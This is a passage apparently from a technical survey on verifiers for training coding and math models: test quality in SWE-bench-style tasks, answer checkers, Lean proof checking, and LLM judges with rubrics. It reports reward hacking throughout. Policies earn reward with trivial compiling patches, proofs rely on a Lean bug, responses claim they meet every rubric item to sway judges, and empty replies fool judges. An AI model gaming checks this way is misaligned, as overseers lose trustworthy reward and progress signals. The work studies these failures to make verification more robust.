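The audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher than the original tasks. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, and on each benchmark the scores from the two sets of tasks overlap. When the gains are averaged over both benchmarks, however, all three runs on audited tasks gained more than any run on the original ones. That ordering would arise by chance one time in twenty if the two sets were equally good, so it is moderate evidence that the audited tasks have a small benefit.

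On a separate set of 100 development tasks, the gap between the models appeared only after the first 40 updates. The average score from training on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% by the end, while the average from training on the audited tasks ended at 53.0%. The researchers reported benchmark scores for each run's best checkpoint on the development tasks, so the scores for the original tasks come from before most of this decline.

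The experiment doesn't show which part of the audit helped. The audited set had fewer tasks with unfair tests, and its never-solved tasks were also more useful because a correct fix could earn the reward. Those tasks supplied 6.9% of the mixed groups, compared with 2.6% in the original set. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the result mostly reflects removing and replacing tasks. The study used one model, one agent program and one source of tasks, and the same flaws might affect larger models differently.

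A model can still learn a great deal from unaudited tasks with imperfect tests. *Arctic-SWE* raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0% by training it on 3,606 tasks from another collection, with their original issues and tests. The paper attributes the gain to careful design of the training system. Cleaner tests may add a few points to a training method that already works.

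### Why stronger tests made no visible difference

For the set with extra tests, the researchers turned the scripts that had exposed false positives into 493 new tests. To avoid creating new false negatives, they kept a test only if the reference fix and every patch not identified as a false positive passed it. This rule meant that the new tests missed some patches known to be wrong. In a task from pydantic, a library for checking data, five of the seven distinct passing patches were wrong. The researchers discarded four of the five new tests because these also rejected patches whose correctness was in doubt, and the remaining test caught only one of the five wrong patches. Overall, the new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training.

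On the tasks with new tests, the average training reward was about 13 points lower than without them, almost entirely because the grading was stricter. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from the earlier runs, which had trained without them, the reward fell by about as much. The policy had barely changed. In the two runs they compared, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained without them.

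Benchmark scores didn't change detectably either, with differences of −0.1 and +1.1 points. False positives may still be harmful, because the new tests missed most of them and the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so a policy that wrote fewer such patches might not score higher. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Arctic-SWE* did find a benefit from strengthening tests it had identified as too lenient, on 4,889 tasks, but with only one training run per condition.

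### What audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro add

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro also take their tests from the code changes that resolved each task, so flaws in these tests are evidence about the kind of tests that training collections use. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. An audit can find tests that are too weak by examining patches that passed, and tests that are too strict by examining attempts that failed.

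OpenAI had already tried to remove overly strict tests when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and the company kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functions missing from the description. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so many valid patches fail before the test starts.

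The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, where overly strict tests are probably more common, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. A model passing a task doesn't prove that the task's tests are fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter name from the project's release notes that the task hadn't stated.

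*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how many tasks are overly strict by having two language models compare every task's description with its fail-to-pass tests. The method flags a task only if both models judge it overly strict. On tasks with known answers, it flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best agents on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

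Difficult tasks might attract such flags for other reasons, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged requirements and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The higher rate for flagged tests supports the judges' flags, but 61% is only an upper limit on the share of those patches that were correct, because some may have been wrong in ways the loosened tests no longer checked.

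Studies also find that some patches pass the tests but are wrong, and their estimates of how many depend on what they count as wrong. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the rest of each project's tests on patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed. They then generated tests to compare the passing patches with the reference fixes, and 29.6% behaved differently. A different behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake, since an issue may allow several. After inspecting a sample by hand, they estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong.

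In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests to cover code that the existing tests didn't reach and to catch plausible but wrong patches that those tests accepted. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. In one task, 25 patches passed the original tests but failed when a database password was a number instead of text. The reference fix converts the password to text, though it's debatable whether the issue requires every patch to do so. Yu and colleagues had to correct a similar problem in their first version, which contained tests tied to the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks.

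Human maintainers hold patches to a higher standard than the tests do. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged, but even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style and code quality, which the tests don't try to measure. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. That seems to contradict the audits of overly strict tests, but the sample was small, and a patch can be functionally correct without being good enough to merge.

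Auditors looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI ran an automated filter over all 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 27.4% of the benchmark broken, while teams of five engineers per task put the figure at 34.1%. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so flaws it tended to miss would be undercounted.

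Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, then reviewed all 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company repaired or removed 480 of them. Of these changes, 247 mainly concerned the grading software or the container, so the total doesn't show how often grades were wrong. In 141 tasks, the main problem was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions never stated. In another 34, the tests checked too little, and an agent could pass one of these tasks by adding a cache that stored nothing.

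Dan and colleagues checked the repaired instructions by giving each set to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix. They kept the repair only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The ordinary admission check doesn't include an independent fix like this, written from the instructions alone. The project took 23 engineers 404 hours, and one independent success still can't prove that the tests would accept every other correct solution.

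### Screening tasks with a model

Training collections contain too many tasks for engineers to solve each one again. *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI judge that the Qwen Team uses to screen them. The judge works inside each task's container, where it can read the code, run commands and inspect the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough for a real attempt, and it can label the tests as consistent with the instructions, stricter or more lenient.

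Some of the tasks the team hand-labelled to evaluate the judge could not be fixed. One issue referred the reader to comments in a private chat channel. Another asked for code to delete a dataset, and its test required a message that reproduced the original programmer's spelling mistake.

The team compared several versions of the judge with these human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that match the human ones, and recall is the share of the human positive labels that the judge also gives. With sample judgments and the reference fix, the judge reached 100% precision and 83% recall on whether the instructions were clear. On whether the tests matched the instructions, it reached 76% precision and 87% recall. Assuming that a positive label means a match, about a quarter of the tasks that the judge approved on this second question had tests that humans considered mismatched.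 The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests check. Without the reference fix, the judge's precision on this question rose to 79% but its recall fell to 79%.

A model the team trained on the filtered tasks scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench than one trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This agrees with the direction of the SWE-Gym audit, but it is weaker evidence about test quality because the team doesn't report matching the two training sets for size and difficulty. The judge also rates each task as a whole and doesn't have to support its verdict with an alternative fix that the tests reject. Zhang and colleagues found that when a single model read the assertions without running any tests, its verdict matched their final one on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. Reading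 the assertions as a first pass might therefore catch most overly strict tests, but they haven't trained a policy on tasks screened that way.

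## What can compilers, proof checkers and answer checkers certify?

Suppose the invoicing program has a function that works out how many rows go on the last page of a list, with 100 rows to a page:

```
int rowsOnLastPage(int total) {
    return total % 100;
}
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder of a division. The function correctly returns 50 for 250 invoices, but it returns 0 for 200 invoices, even though the last page has a full 100 rows. The table lists five checks, from the weakest guarantee to the strongest, and shows how this function does on each.

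| Check | What acceptance establishes | Result for this function |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the grammar of the programming language | Accepted |
| Type checking | Each operation gets the kind of value it needs, such as a whole number | Accepted |
| Running | The program doesn't crash on the inputs tried | Accepted |
| Comparison with a reference answer | The output for one input matches the known answer | Accepted for 250, rejected for 200 |
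| Proof of a formal specification | The stated property holds for every input it covers | No valid proof exists, if the specification is right |

A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, does the first two checks. Its rejections are much more informative than its acceptances, because code that doesn't compile can't be a correct fix, but an incorrect fix can still compile.

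### Partial rewards for code that compiles

Some recipes turn the list into a tiered reward. An attempt might get 0 if the code doesn't compile, 0.2 if it compiles, 0.5 if it also runs without crashing and 1 if it passes the tests. Masud and colleagues report that CodeRL, a 2022 system for writing programs, used graded penalties of this kind. Like other partial credit, the tiers give GRPO a training signal when no attempt passes the tests.

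A model rewarded for compiling may learn something useless. Suppose compiling alone earns 0.5, and eight attempts at the invoicing bug all fail the tests. Two replace the body of the function with `return 0;`, which compiles. The other six try to rewrite the paging code but leave compile errors. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so the two trivial attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the six serious ones get −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the two attempts had fixed the bug and earned 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of the six had succeeded and earned 1, it would get +2.12, but the trivial attempts would still get +0.71 each. GRPO discourages them only when the group's mean reward rises above 0.5.

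In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards on software that had stopped compiling. The agent gets the error report and the repository and has to repair the build. The tasks have no tests, and an agent can make the code compile by commenting out the faulty part. They therefore gave a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a language model, Kimi K2.5, judged the patch functionally equivalent to the developer's own repair, stripped of unrelated changes. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,110 tasks, with eight attempts per task, and tested it on 400 others.

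When the reward required only that a patch compile, the share of patches that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, while the share that were also correct stayed flat or declined slightly. With the layered reward, the share of correct patches rose from 38.5% before training to 48.0%. Adding scores for individual steps raised it to about 53%.

The middle tier made little difference to accuracy. Li and colleagues continued training the same partly trained model in two runs, one with the layered reward and one with a reward of 1 for a correct repair and 0 for everything else. The layered run ended at 48.0% and the all-or-nothing run at 47.5%, a difference of two tasks out of 400. The all-or-nothing run did get worse at using its tools, as the share of its attempted edits that succeeded fell from 79.1% to 71.7%. The experiment therefore gives good reason to check more than compilation, but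 only weak evidence for giving half the reward for it.

### Error messages as feedback

Compilers and interpreters also produce error messages, which an agent can use during an attempt. Li and colleagues gave their agent a compile command, so it could find and correct a type error before ending the attempt.

*Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses errors in the weight update. Its algorithm, GVPO, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The agent writes Python code to do a user's errand and reads the result or error after each step. When it stops, unit tests check the final state of the apps.

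GVPO starts from the attempt's reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the advantage of each step whose code raised an error. The rule is as follows, according to a secondhand summary, Paper Notes' *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents*:

| Advantage of the whole attempt | Steps that ran | Steps that raised an error |
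|---|---|---|
| Positive | Unchanged | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −0.2 |
| Negative | Unchanged | Multiplied by 1.2 |

In a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.5, a step that crashed gets −0.6. In a successful attempt, a crashed step gets neither credit nor blame, which makes sense because the error may have led the agent to the solution. The middle row lets the agent learn from groups where every attempt earned the same reward, which plain GRPO can't do. The trained agent spent nearly half its steps reading the apps' documentation and had the lowest rate of failed code among the methods compared.

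GVPO completed 49.4% of the tasks on AppWorld's harder test set, which includes apps that don't appear in training. The untrained model completed 18.9% and GRPO 38.5%, according to Paper Notes. Dai and colleagues report that GVPO beat LOOP, the strongest earlier method for a model of that size, by 3.7 points. But Pu and colleagues list a higher score for LOOP, which cuts the lead to 2.2 points, and the two methods tie at 72.6% on the easier test set.

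It is also unclear how much the error signal contributed, because none of the variants in the summary removes only the error corrections. Changing how GVPO averages the loss over tokens lowered the score on the harder test to 34.6%, a drop far larger than GVPO's lead over LOOP.

Pu and colleagues later reached 67.6% on the harder set by rewarding only complete success. Their model was smaller but newer, they used groups of 32 attempts instead of eight, and they allowed longer attempts at test time than in training. With the training limits at test time, the model averaged 54.6%. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed instead lowered the score on the easier set by 1.8 points. An agent can do well on AppWorld without error-based corrections, although nobody has tested whether adding them to this method would help.

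### Answer checkers

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the verifier compares the model's final answer with the reference. It first extracts the answer from the response, often from a box that the prompt told the model to use. It then normalises the answers by removing differences that don't matter, such as spaces or dollar signs. Finally, it tests whether the two are equivalent by comparing them as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. If the response ends with "1/2." and the reference is 0.5, the verifier has to drop the full stop and recognise that the fraction equals the decimal.

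Each step can go wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing only the extraction method can shift a model's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how often checkers reject a correct answer because of its form. The method takes a reference answer, rewrites it in a way that can't change its meaning, such as by adding a full stop, and has the checker compare the two. Rejecting such a rewrite is always an error, so no human grading is needed. The audit used 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewrite, some of which deliberately changed the meaning. It tested four checkers, two of which were different settings of math-verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face.

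| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser derived from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Comparison by text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | Unsimplified answers it couldn't process |
| math-verify, default setting for LaTeX (mathematical typesetting code) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

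The two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Spaces and punctuation, not difficult mathematics, caused 93% of the failures with the default setting. The second checker in the table never rejected equivalent answers but returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. A training system that scored a missing verdict as zero would still penalize those correct answers.

That checker also accepted wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Xin tested it on answers that were off by one. It rejected all 1,081 with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference answer of 10,000 or more. The overall error rate of 16% doesn't show that the errors depend on the size of the answer.

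The range from 53.8% to 95.2% somewhat overstates the difference between checkers. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is designed to handle, so the number of comparisons varied from 22,953 to 31,266, although the paper describes the inputs as identical. About 2,000 of the reference answers were invented to cover rare forms, and without them the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%. Models also don't produce these rewrites in the proportions tested, so the figures aren't the error rates to expect in training.

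Studies of real model answers also find that most checker errors are false negatives. In the results that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7–14% of the correct answers. On general science questions, where answers vary more in wording, they rejected 42–65% of the correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct.

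Even a perfect answer checker certifies only the final answer. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, such as two mistakes that cancel out, and get the full reward.

### Proof checkers

A formal specification states a requirement in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. For the paging function, it could require that, for every total above 0, the result is from 1 to 100 and the total minus the result is a multiple of 100. For 200 invoices, only a result of 100 meets these conditions. A proof that a function satisfies this specification covers every possible total, while a test covers one.

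Lean is a programming language for writing such statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. When Lean is used as a verifier in training, the developers fix the statement, the policy writes the proof, and the reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof.

The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses what its author meant. If the paging specification omitted "at least 1", the faulty function would satisfy it, because 0 is at most 100 and 200 − 0 is a multiple of 100. A policy could then write that function, prove that it meets the specification and earn the full reward.

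*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks, which are collections of formal mathematics problems, and found that such mistakes are common. Some come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. Other statements leave out a condition or drop half of the question. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, which made the theorem trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction.

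The automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 benchmark versions containing 10,318 problems in total. The number of warnings differs from the number of defective problems because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are false alarms. On one benchmark, a language model that reviewed the warnings dismissed 35% of them. For 398 findings, the software produced a machine-checked proof of a defect, for example a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of these involved unsafe axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

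Defects in problem statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven defects. Of two models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, many statements were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the models' scores. In training, an impossible statement gives GRPO no learning signal, like a test suite that rejects every fix. A statement that is too weak can reward the policy for proving something easier than the developers intended.

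The risk grows when software writes the statements. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates a proposed answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct.

The software around the kernel also has to be sound. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that graders use up-to-date versions and check which axioms a proof relies on.

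### Exposing bad specifications by proof

When an agent can't prove a specification, the agent may be too weak or the specification may be impossible. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that lets the agent settle the question. It contains 43 Lean software projects based on real repositories, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. In the main version, the agent writes the functions and proves that they meet all the specifications. In another version, it is given reference functions and writes only the proofs.

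The agent can also submit a proof that the task is flawed. Each specification in Vero is a statement about an arbitrary set of functions, so Lean can express the claim that no code satisfies it. The benchmark accepts proofs of three kinds of defect: the reference code violates a specification, no code can satisfy a specification, or several specifications contradict each other although code could satisfy each one alone.

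One contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses the equals sign as padding. One specification required a function to recognise the equals sign as padding, while another required it to reject every character in a range that included the equals sign. Both specifications had passed the compiler and a manual review. GPT-5.5 proved in one line that no function could satisfy both, and the researchers excluded the equals sign from the range.

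While Ye and colleagues were building Vero, this process exposed 38 defective specifications in nine of the 43 projects. Eighteen came from mistranslated definitions and 17 from missing conditions. For example, three specifications stated that combining two lists of bits preserves the length of the first, which is false if the second is shorter. The team reviewed each finding by hand, because a proof of a defect doesn't show how to repair it. Their first repair for one group of specifications was wrong. They then proved that the reference code satisfied the corrected versions of seven specifications in one project.

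The method can't detect a specification that is merely too weak. The paging specification without "at least 1" would pass, since the correct function satisfies it. Ye and colleagues therefore also reviewed every specification by hand.

Vero's results include code that meets its specifications but would be too slow to use. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference code uses an efficient but intricate algorithm of 409 lines, and no agent could prove all its properties. When free to write their own code, three of the four agents replaced it with 164 lines that try every possible assignment and keep the cheapest. That made the proofs much easier, and all three agents completed the project. For 20 workers and 20 jobs, the program would have to compare about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, but the specifications don't limit running time.

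## When can a language model act as the grader?

A time limit in a test can catch a slow program, but other requirements are hard to turn into a test or a formal specification. Suppose the invoicing company now wants a web page where customers can look up and pay their invoices. A test can check that the amount due is correct, but not that the layout is clear. Research reports are also hard to test, because two good reports on the same question may have almost no sentences in common. When an agent builds a large project from a short description, it chooses the file structure and internal functions itself, so developers can't write tests in advance that fit every valid design.

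When tests can't fully grade a task, a language model can act as a judge. It examines the result and gives a verdict, which becomes the reward. A judge can assess qualities that tests miss, but it makes more mistakes than tests do, and Gupta and Joshi found that most judges err towards accepting bad work. Judges do better when they have something concrete to work from, such as a reference answer, a specific criterion or the behaviour of a running program.

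### Comparing a response with a reference answer

The simplest judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt. It receives the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the answers match. This is useful when a correct answer can be worded in many ways, as in the science questions on which rule-based checkers rejected about half of the correct answers.

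A language model judge can grade mathematics less accurately than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, if a policy gets 20 out of 100 answers right, the judge accepts about 17 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, so most of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the policy gets 80 right, the judge accepts about 67 correct answers and 7 wrong ones. An answer the judge accepts is therefore much less likely to be correct on hard tasks than on easy ones.

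One way to limit the damage is to apply the rule first and consult a model only when the rule rejects an answer. TinyV does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower, but its developers didn't report how often the verifier accepts wrong answers.

Some judges even accept responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed, and then tested judges on ten empty or generic responses, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Across all five of the study's question sets, o1 averaged 6.0%. Larger models weren't always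 safer, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9% on the multi-subject questions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current judges.

Training judges on known failures helped. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 written solutions, labelled these as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A judge fine-tuned on the whole set accepted almost none of the ten responses, which it hadn't seen in training, and still agreed closely with human graders on real answers. However, the researchers didn't train a policy against this judge. Gupta and Joshi describe another project in which researchers hardened judges in a similar way, then searched for new weaknesses and found inputs that the judges wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time.

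### Grading against a rubric

If a task has no single right answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to check one by one. Each criterion has a weight, and some describe features the result should not have. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

reward = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) ÷ (sum of all weights)

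A rubric for the invoice page might give a weight of 3 to showing due dates, 2 to a working search box and 2 to fitting on a phone screen. It might also include an unwanted feature, such as showing another customer's invoices, with a weight of 3 that the page earns by avoiding it. A page that does everything right except fit on a phone gets (3 + 2 + 3) ÷ 10, or 0.8. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following complex instructions, gives a reward of 1 only if the response meets every criterion, so the same page would get 0.

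Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well judges apply rubrics when grading answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They compared each judge with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
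|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts, so they aren't comparable with the MATH-500 figures. Only some of those verdicts concern unmet criteria, so a judge is more likely to credit an unmet criterion than the table suggests.

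The judges' false positives fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response didn't state. In the rest, the response covered a related point or the right general topic, but not the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same for both. Splitting compound criteria into single ones would presumably prevent many of the first group.

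A policy can also learn to produce what a judge wrongly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited as training went on, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. An error rate measured before training may therefore underestimate how often the judge will err during training.

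*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that flattery, self-praise and length can all sway rubric judges. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the policy began adding statements that its response met every requirement. The researchers added two criteria for the judge to use in checking for such attempts to influence it, and the problem disappeared from their experiments. They also trained the judge with reinforcement learning, which raised its score for agreement with humans from 0.656 to 0.728.

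### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse work if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on a policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, using the three stronger models to compare its answers from before and after training. The models rated the trained policy's answer higher on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but rated the original policy's answer higher on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

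On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell slightly.

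A better judge reduced the drop in overall quality on medical questions from 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini to about one point with GPT-OSS-120B. The exact sizes are uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run and the judges of overall quality are language models too. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, but this is less reassuring than it seems because 76% of the weight in those rubrics also rewards answers for including things.

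The fix has to start with the rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rubrics written with the help of reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, against 32.0 for rubrics written without them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't settle on one template that satisfies the whole list. It grades all attempts at a task on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within the group stays fair. This makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

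### Repeated scoring and panels of judges

Judges that give whole-number scores often can't separate two attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary judges gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their method averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. Suppose a judge rates two fixes from 1 to 20. For the first, it assigns 60% probability to a score of 14 and 40% to 15. For the second, it assigns 90% to 14 and 10% to 13. An ordinary judge outputs the most likely score, so both fixes get 14. The weighted averages are 14.4 and 13.9, so the first fix ranks higher.

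The method can also average over repeated gradings and over several criteria. Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task. Using a 20-level scale instead of the coarsest one raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Grading 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75–76% for each alone. These gains are consistent but small, and more than a fifth of the comparisons were still wrong.

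The method needs no training and works well for choosing among finished attempts, reaching 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified. A perfect judge choosing from all attempts on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard would have reached 98.9%. It is less clear how useful the method is as a training reward. When the researchers added its scores as extra feedback in GRPO training on mathematics, the policy learned only about 1.1 times as efficiently as without them.

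Another common idea is to let several models vote, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

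effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of counting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

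Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. The tasks also didn't involve code. But the judges were worth only about two votes on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, so the problem isn't limited to one kind of question. A developer who pays for nine opinions may do better to find the best judge for the task, or to add a different kind of evidence, such as a test run.

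### Training a model to verify

Developers can also train a verifier specifically to grade. A scalar reward model reads a response and outputs one number without explanation. A generative verifier writes an analysis before its verdict, which lets it work through the solution, but a plausible mistake in the solution can still mislead the verifier.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to make it harder to mislead a verifier that writes out its analysis. Their verifier checks a mathematical solution in two directions. The forward check tests whether each step from the problem to the answer justifies the next. The backward check starts from the answer and tests whether it meets all the conditions in the problem. In both, the verifier plans what to check, runs Python code for calculations and then decides whether the solution is correct.

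The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on about 15,000 examples of verification that reached the right verdict. They then trained it with GRPO on 50,000 more samples. The reward was 1 if the model correctly judged whether the solution was right and −1 otherwise, so the training required problems with known answers.

To test the verifier, they had it choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem:

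| Verifier | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason | 72.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores steps | 70.2% | 46.7% |
| AgentV-RL with Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 53.3% |

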